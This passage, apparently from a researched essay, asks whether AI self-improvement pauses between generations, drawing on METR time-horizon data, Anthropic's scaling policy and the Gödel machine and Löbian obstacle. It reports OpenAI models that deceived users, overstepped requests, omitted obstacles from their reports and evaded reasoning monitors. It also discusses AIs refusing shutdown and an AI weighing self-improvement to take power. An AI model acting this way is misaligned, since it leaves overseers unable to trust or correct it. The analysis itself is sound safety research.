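| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 500 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

All three columns describe the same model, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and the chance of winning levels off. An observer might therefore report a plateau in year five after plotting only the chance of winning, or explosive growth after plotting the odds.

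Scores on a benchmark with a maximum flatten as they approach it, even if models keep improving steadily. If each new model fails half as many tasks as the last, scores might go from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, with each gain smaller than the one before. If a few tasks are faulty and impossible to complete, scores will stop rising before they reach 100%. A new, harder benchmark then seems to restart progress, and the two curves together look like two stages.

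Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they have no maximum, but a set of tasks can still be too easy. By January 2026, METR's set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. This made the estimate for Opus 4.6 very uncertain rather than flattening the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's time horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 13 months.

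This makes it hard to know even whether a forecast was right. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecast looked much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the forecast may still have been too low.

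A shortening doubling time for AI time horizons is not, by itself, evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Some researchers expect an AI with fully general human abilities to have an infinite time horizon, because it could work on a task of any length as well as a person could. If so, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, even if the underlying ability improved at a steady rate.

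Graphing progress by public release date adds steps that come from the release schedule. A company may use a model for research for months before releasing it, or may never release it, as with Model 2. METR therefore dated each of Anthropic's models from the day most employees could use it. On a graph of public releases, the flat stretch before a new model would include time when the company was already using it.

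### Why experts disagree about the same data

Even perfect measurements might not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind:

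- In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next until people have almost no part in it.
- In the "fizzle" model, AI also does a growing share, but the research no longer produces enough to drive further gains, and capability levels off early.
- In the model based on Amdahl's law, AI automates some kinds of work but not others, so the remaining human work limits the pace.
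- In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

None of these models includes repeated plateaus. The expanding pie comes closest to a sequence of stages, because people repeatedly move on to work that AI can't do, but AI's capability can rise throughout.

Optimists, who expect fast AI progress, and sceptics, who expect slow progress, can each explain away evidence against their view. When models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software tools, which developers would soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, optimists expect the remaining tasks to follow. Sceptics reply that the automated tasks were easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only brings AI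 to the next obstacle sooner.

METR's results from November 2026 fit both views. Models match skilled people at coding, Anthropic is moving faster, and METR sees no obvious bottleneck, as one would expect before an explosion. But most of the evidence of acceleration comes from well-specified tasks, and models are still poor at designing evaluations, as one would expect if judgement were about to become the limit. Toner and colleagues point out that a bottleneck nobody has seen may not exist or may not have started to matter yet.

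They suggest observations that would be more informative. One is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, which would favour the expanding pie. Another is how much computing power a company gives to AI-designed experiments, which would indicate how far its leaders trust AI's research taste. They also arrange the skills of AI research on a ladder of engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy, and suggest timing how long AI takes to reach each rung. However, the rungs overlap, and benchmarks for the upper two did not exist when they wrote. Good evidence about those two might appear only shortly before full automation.

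### Which plateaus the record excludes

The record since 2024 is strong evidence against a staged model in which capability stops rising for a year or more between stages. A year without progress would leave time horizons at about a tenth of what the current trend predicts, and a gap that large would soon be detectable even with METR's wide confidence intervals.

Shorter plateaus are much harder to rule out. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, equal to almost eight months of progress at the current pace. Comparisons between models are more precise than this interval, because the models attempt the same tasks and their estimates share some errors. Even so, progress could stop for two or three months before each new model without showing clearly in the data. A plateau in judgement could go unnoticed for even longer, since METR has only begun to measure such abilities.

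The record is more useful for testing whether each stage stabilises before the next. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete one-hour tasks about half the time. A year later, Opus 4.6 could complete them about 80% of the time, but it could already complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. If each ability had to become dependable before the next could begin, the length of task that models complete half the time should have stayed near an hour until they rarely failed at hour-long tasks.

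The staged model also claims that abilities improve in a fixed order and that later abilities depend on earlier ones. An overall index can't test either claim, because it can rise at the same rate whichever abilities improve first. METR's assessment is relevant to whether agents drive their own improvement, since it attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. But that AI was mainly helping people do research. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers had seen "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

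## Pauses made on purpose between generations

Frontier AI has shown no long plateau since 2024, but a deliberate pause could still stop capability from rising for a while. An AI might delay building its successor until it trusted the result, or its developers might hold back the next generation until they had checked the current one. Either choice would produce the stable intervals that the staged model requires, even if the technology allowed faster progress.

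### Waiting for a proof

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is an extreme case of caution. One part of this hypothetical program works on its task. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, surroundings and goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The machine makes a change only if it can prove that

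expected reward if it rewrites itself now > expected reward if it keeps searching

The right-hand side includes any better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose it finds a rewrite that would raise its expected reward from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If continuing the search has an expected reward of 125, the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching.

This pause has no fixed length. It could last forever, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, and "this rewrite would help" might be one of them. Once the machine has a proof, it rewrites itself at once and can begin its next search immediately. A graph of its ability would have level stretches while it searched, but no earlier gain would be settling during them. If the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, a rewrite that the machine has proved beneficial could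 still break the machine.

An AI that requires proof before it acts has particular trouble with successors that reason as well as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose agent A wants to build agent B. Both use the same formal system of axioms and rules, T, and act only after proving in T that the action is safe.

1. Before building B, A must prove that everything B does will be safe.
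2. A can't check B's actions one by one, because B will meet situations that A hasn't foreseen.
3. A does know that B acts only on proofs. So it needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S itself. If T could prove the principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.
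5. A therefore can't approve B, even though B follows exactly the same rules as A.

A simple case makes the theorem less surprising. Let S be "0 = 1". T can prove that S is false, so if T also proved "if T proves S, then S is true", it would prove that T never proves 0 = 1. T would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

A could instead build a successor that uses a weaker system, because a strong system can prove that some weaker ones are reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker one, and so on. If A could step down only ten levels of strength, its line would end after ten generations. Researchers later found partial ways around the obstacle. In logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later estimates.

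Trusting successors too readily causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time it likes. If it is certain that its successor will press the button, it can leave the job undone, and the successor can reason the same way about the next agent, so no agent ever presses it. Turchin describes a similar "optimization trap", in which an AI finds further improvement so promising that it never returns to its original problem. Pausing self-improvement can therefore be useful to an AI because it has other work to do.

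### Testing a successor

An agent that accepts tests instead of proofs avoids the Löbian obstacle, but tests take time. Turchin considers testing the slowest part of self-improvement, because an AI's possible states multiply exponentially as it gains variables. A program with 20 on-off settings has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. If an agent had to test a fixed share of them, going from 20 settings to 40 would require about a million times as much testing. Real tests don't need to cover every combination, but an agent that doesn't test more as it grows more complex may accumulate hidden faults.

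Confirming a small gain also takes time. Turchin cites a chess programmer who estimated that verifying a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. Even 10,000 games may be too few. If there were no draws, a new version that was no better than the old one would still win at least 5,050 of them by luck about one time in six. With 40,000 games, it would win at least the same share by luck only about one time in 44.

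Once an AI is better than people at a task, its developers may also have no problems of known difficulty left to test it on. It could compete against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did, but winning wouldn't show that the new version was safe.

Testing leads to what Turchin calls the "parent and child" problem. A program that edits its own code while running may crash, so an AI would probably edit a copy and start that on another computer. The original AI, the parent, would then have to check that the copy, its child, was more capable, had no serious bugs and still shared its goals. The parent would need to be able to switch the child off before the child could resist. If the child passed, the parent would have to be willing to switch itself off, and either could refuse to be switched off. A big jump in ability makes it easier to confirm that the child is better but harder to control it, which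 is a good argument for small steps with a check after each one.

Turchin expects radical changes to an AI's architecture or goals to alternate with periods of gradual improvement, in which the AI learns, gets more hardware and adds new subprograms. This is close to the staged model, since each radical change needs preparation and opens new possibilities for gradual progress. But capability keeps rising between radical changes, so the gradual periods are not plateaus.

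### Would an AI choose to wait?

An AI that wants some outcome has a reason to want its successor to pursue the same outcome. If it can't ensure this, building a much stronger successor may be worse than building none, because the successor would be better at pursuing the wrong goal. The AI would face the same alignment problem its developers faced when they built it, and it might well wait until it had a solution.

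Turchin puts the choice as a comparison of probabilities. An AI trying to take power from humanity would not begin extensive self-improvement if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is its chance of success as it is, p₂ is its chance after improving itself, and p₃ is the chance that the improvement doesn't destroy it. The same comparison applies to harmless goals if p₃ also covers the chance that the AI's goals survive. Suppose p₁ is 60%, p₂ is 90% and p₃ is 60%. Improving would give a 54% chance of success, so the AI is better off staying as it is. If a month of testing would raise p₃ to 80%, improving after the month would give 72%. The AI should then test for a month and go ahead, so the pause ends once testing has reduced the risk enough.

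Latta (2025), in *Could Self-Awareness Naturally Regulate Superintelligence?*, goes further and proposes that an AI able to model itself might develop "recursive brakes" without anyone building them in. There are four:

- The continuity brake limits the AI to small changes, with an audit after each, so that it remains recognisably the same system.
- The epistemic brake blocks a change until simulations make the AI confident enough that it will still work, for example more than 99.999% confident.
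- The ethical brake blocks changes that would cause harm or conflict with the AI's values.
- The existential brake limits growth so that the AI's understanding of itself and its purpose keeps up with its abilities.

An AI with all four would behave much as the staged model describes. How long it paused would depend mainly on what it had to test. Suppose it took the epistemic brake to mean that a new version should fail at fewer than one job in 100,000. To be 95% confident of this, it would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If each trial took an hour and the AI could run 1,000 copies at once, testing would take 12.5 days. But some faults appear only in long projects, and if each trial took a month, testing would take 25 years.

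The weak point of Latta's proposal is the claim that the brakes would appear by themselves. The proposal is purely conceptual, and Latta leaves experiments to future work. An AI could understand itself well and still not want to stay as it is, just as someone can know their own personality and want to change it.

Competition also weakens the case for waiting. In the example above, suppose a rival is improving itself, which cuts the AI's chance of success without improvement from 60% to 30%. Suppose also that losing a month to the rival would cut the chance after testing by a third, from 72% to 48%. Improving immediately still gives 54%, so the AI should now skip the tests. Turchin similarly expects a young AI with rivals to risk radical changes, and many such AIs to fail, while an AI with no rivals left would change slowly and safely. But an AI in a great hurry may have no time to prepare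 a radical change, and would then keep making small improvements.

Most systems don't require proof. The self-editing agents described earlier relied on tests instead, and AI companies have never proved that a frontier model is safe before using it to help build the next. An agent that accepts some risk of failure can proceed as soon as its test results are good enough, and developers can make those tests short.

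An AI may also be indifferent to changes in its goals. It might care only about its current task, or about doing whatever its developers want, including helping them train a successor with different goals. Even an AI that wanted to preserve its goals would have little reason to pause before most changes to its harness. The imagined repair agent could add a store of notes with little risk to its goals, while retraining its model could change them. If such an agent paused, it would do so before certain kinds of change, not at regular intervals.

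Anthropic thinks AI systems that build their own successors might be wise enough to stop if they couldn't solve the alignment problem, or today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. Because nobody can yet predict which will happen, a reliable pause would have to come from developers.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic once promised to pause training a model that passed a set capability threshold unless it was sure the model was safe, Semafor reports. It dropped this promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

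The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It contains a threshold for automated AI research that a model can cross in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. "Sustained" means over at least three model generations.
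- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold. Doubling the pace is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI's help doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

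Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In early November 2026 the company said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra's view is reasonable, since the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, and METR thought it was the main one. However, METR's range extended well below a doubling, and its baseline included a slow period at Anthropic, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. The evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic is close to the threshold, but doesn't settle whether it has crossed it.

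Crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable" in the policy's terms but doesn't automatically stop development. If the public version of a risk report on such a model leaves out information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop training in the meantime. Anthropic also plans stronger security, fuller logs of its AI development and regular alignment assessments, but it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments".

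Whether Anthropic has to delay depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good overall |
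| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it hasn't promised to. It argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it means the commitment to pause is weakest when competition is most intense.

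### Conditions for a joint pause

In June 2026, Anthropic set out what a wider pause would need. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if others verifiably did so.

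Verification is the hardest part of a pause. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built systems to verify arms-control treaties, but doing so took decades. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it thinks this would mostly change which company was in front. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy research organisation, thinks Anthropic was right to issue a warning but understated how hard the technology will be to control.

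A joint pause by AI companies would be a response to danger and wouldn't recur after every generation. Companies might go through many generations without pausing, then agree to one long pause when AI was about to take over research completely. That agreement would divide self-improvement into two periods.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a smaller test of whether developers will wait. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

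On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). These faults become more dangerous the longer a model works unaided, and working unaided for long periods was expected to be this model's greatest strength.

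OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra model. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

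OpenAI continued its development work during those weeks. It had a more capable successor ready for release within 50 days, and it went ahead with another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra, publishing the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for it on October 26. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release, but cancelling a release doesn't by itself prevent researchers from using a model. This matters for self-improvement because a model can help build its successor without being released. OpenAI's earlier pause in reinforcement learning, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, came closer to interrupting self-improvement.

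It is also unclear how much the delay improved safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles in reports on its work. It showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on tests that are becoming less reliable mean OpenAI is losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much safer than the cancelled model, since OpenAI chose to release it.

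In the staged model, each generation becomes stable before the next one builds on it. Here OpenAI checked a model, judged that it was not safe enough, and kept it from customers. It then went on to another model without waiting for the faulty one to become reliable.

### When reviews take longer than generations

Even developers who want to wait will give up more progress by doing so as generation times shrink. Suppose a thorough safety review takes six weeks. That is a quarter of a 24-week development cycle, but longer than a whole four-week cycle. The developers can start the next generation only after the review, or start it immediately and run the review alongside.

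| Development time per generation | Total time if developers wait for the review | Slowdown from waiting | Successors finished by the end of the review if they don't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 30 weeks | 1.25 times | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 18 weeks | 1.5 times | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 2.5 times | 1 |
| 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 times | 3 |

If each generation takes 24 weeks, reviewers who find a serious fault can still warn developers early in the next cycle, but if each takes two weeks, the faulty model may have helped build three successors by then. Waiting for the review before starting the next generation prevents this, but a company that waits takes four times as long per generation as a rival that doesn't.

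Anthropic's existing reporting schedule would lag behind four-week generations. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, so between three and six generations could pass between reports. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. On a four-week cycle, that model would already have a successor by the deadline.

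Frequent reviews can take up time that teams could spend improving the tests. For this reason, Anthropic stopped doing a full assessment every three months in 2024. It switched to one after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute increases fourfold in about seven and a half months. At 81-fold growth, this takes less than four months, so full assessments would have been almost as frequent as before.

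AI could make reviews faster, because it can read logs much faster than people can and run many short tests at once. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. But AI can't shorten a test for a fault that takes six weeks to appear. Anthropic also warns that by the time its threshold applies, AI may be producing much of the evidence about its own safety and may be able to manipulate it. Human reviewers would then need more time to check the evidence while the generations were getting shorter.

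A company could compromise by giving most generations a quick test and only some a full review. Suppose each generation takes four weeks to build and one week to test, except that every sixth generation gets a six-week full review instead of the quick test. Six generations would take 35 weeks, compared with 24 weeks without checks and 60 weeks with a full review each time. But a fault the quick tests missed could pass to five successors before the full review found it, and the company might have to discard all six models.
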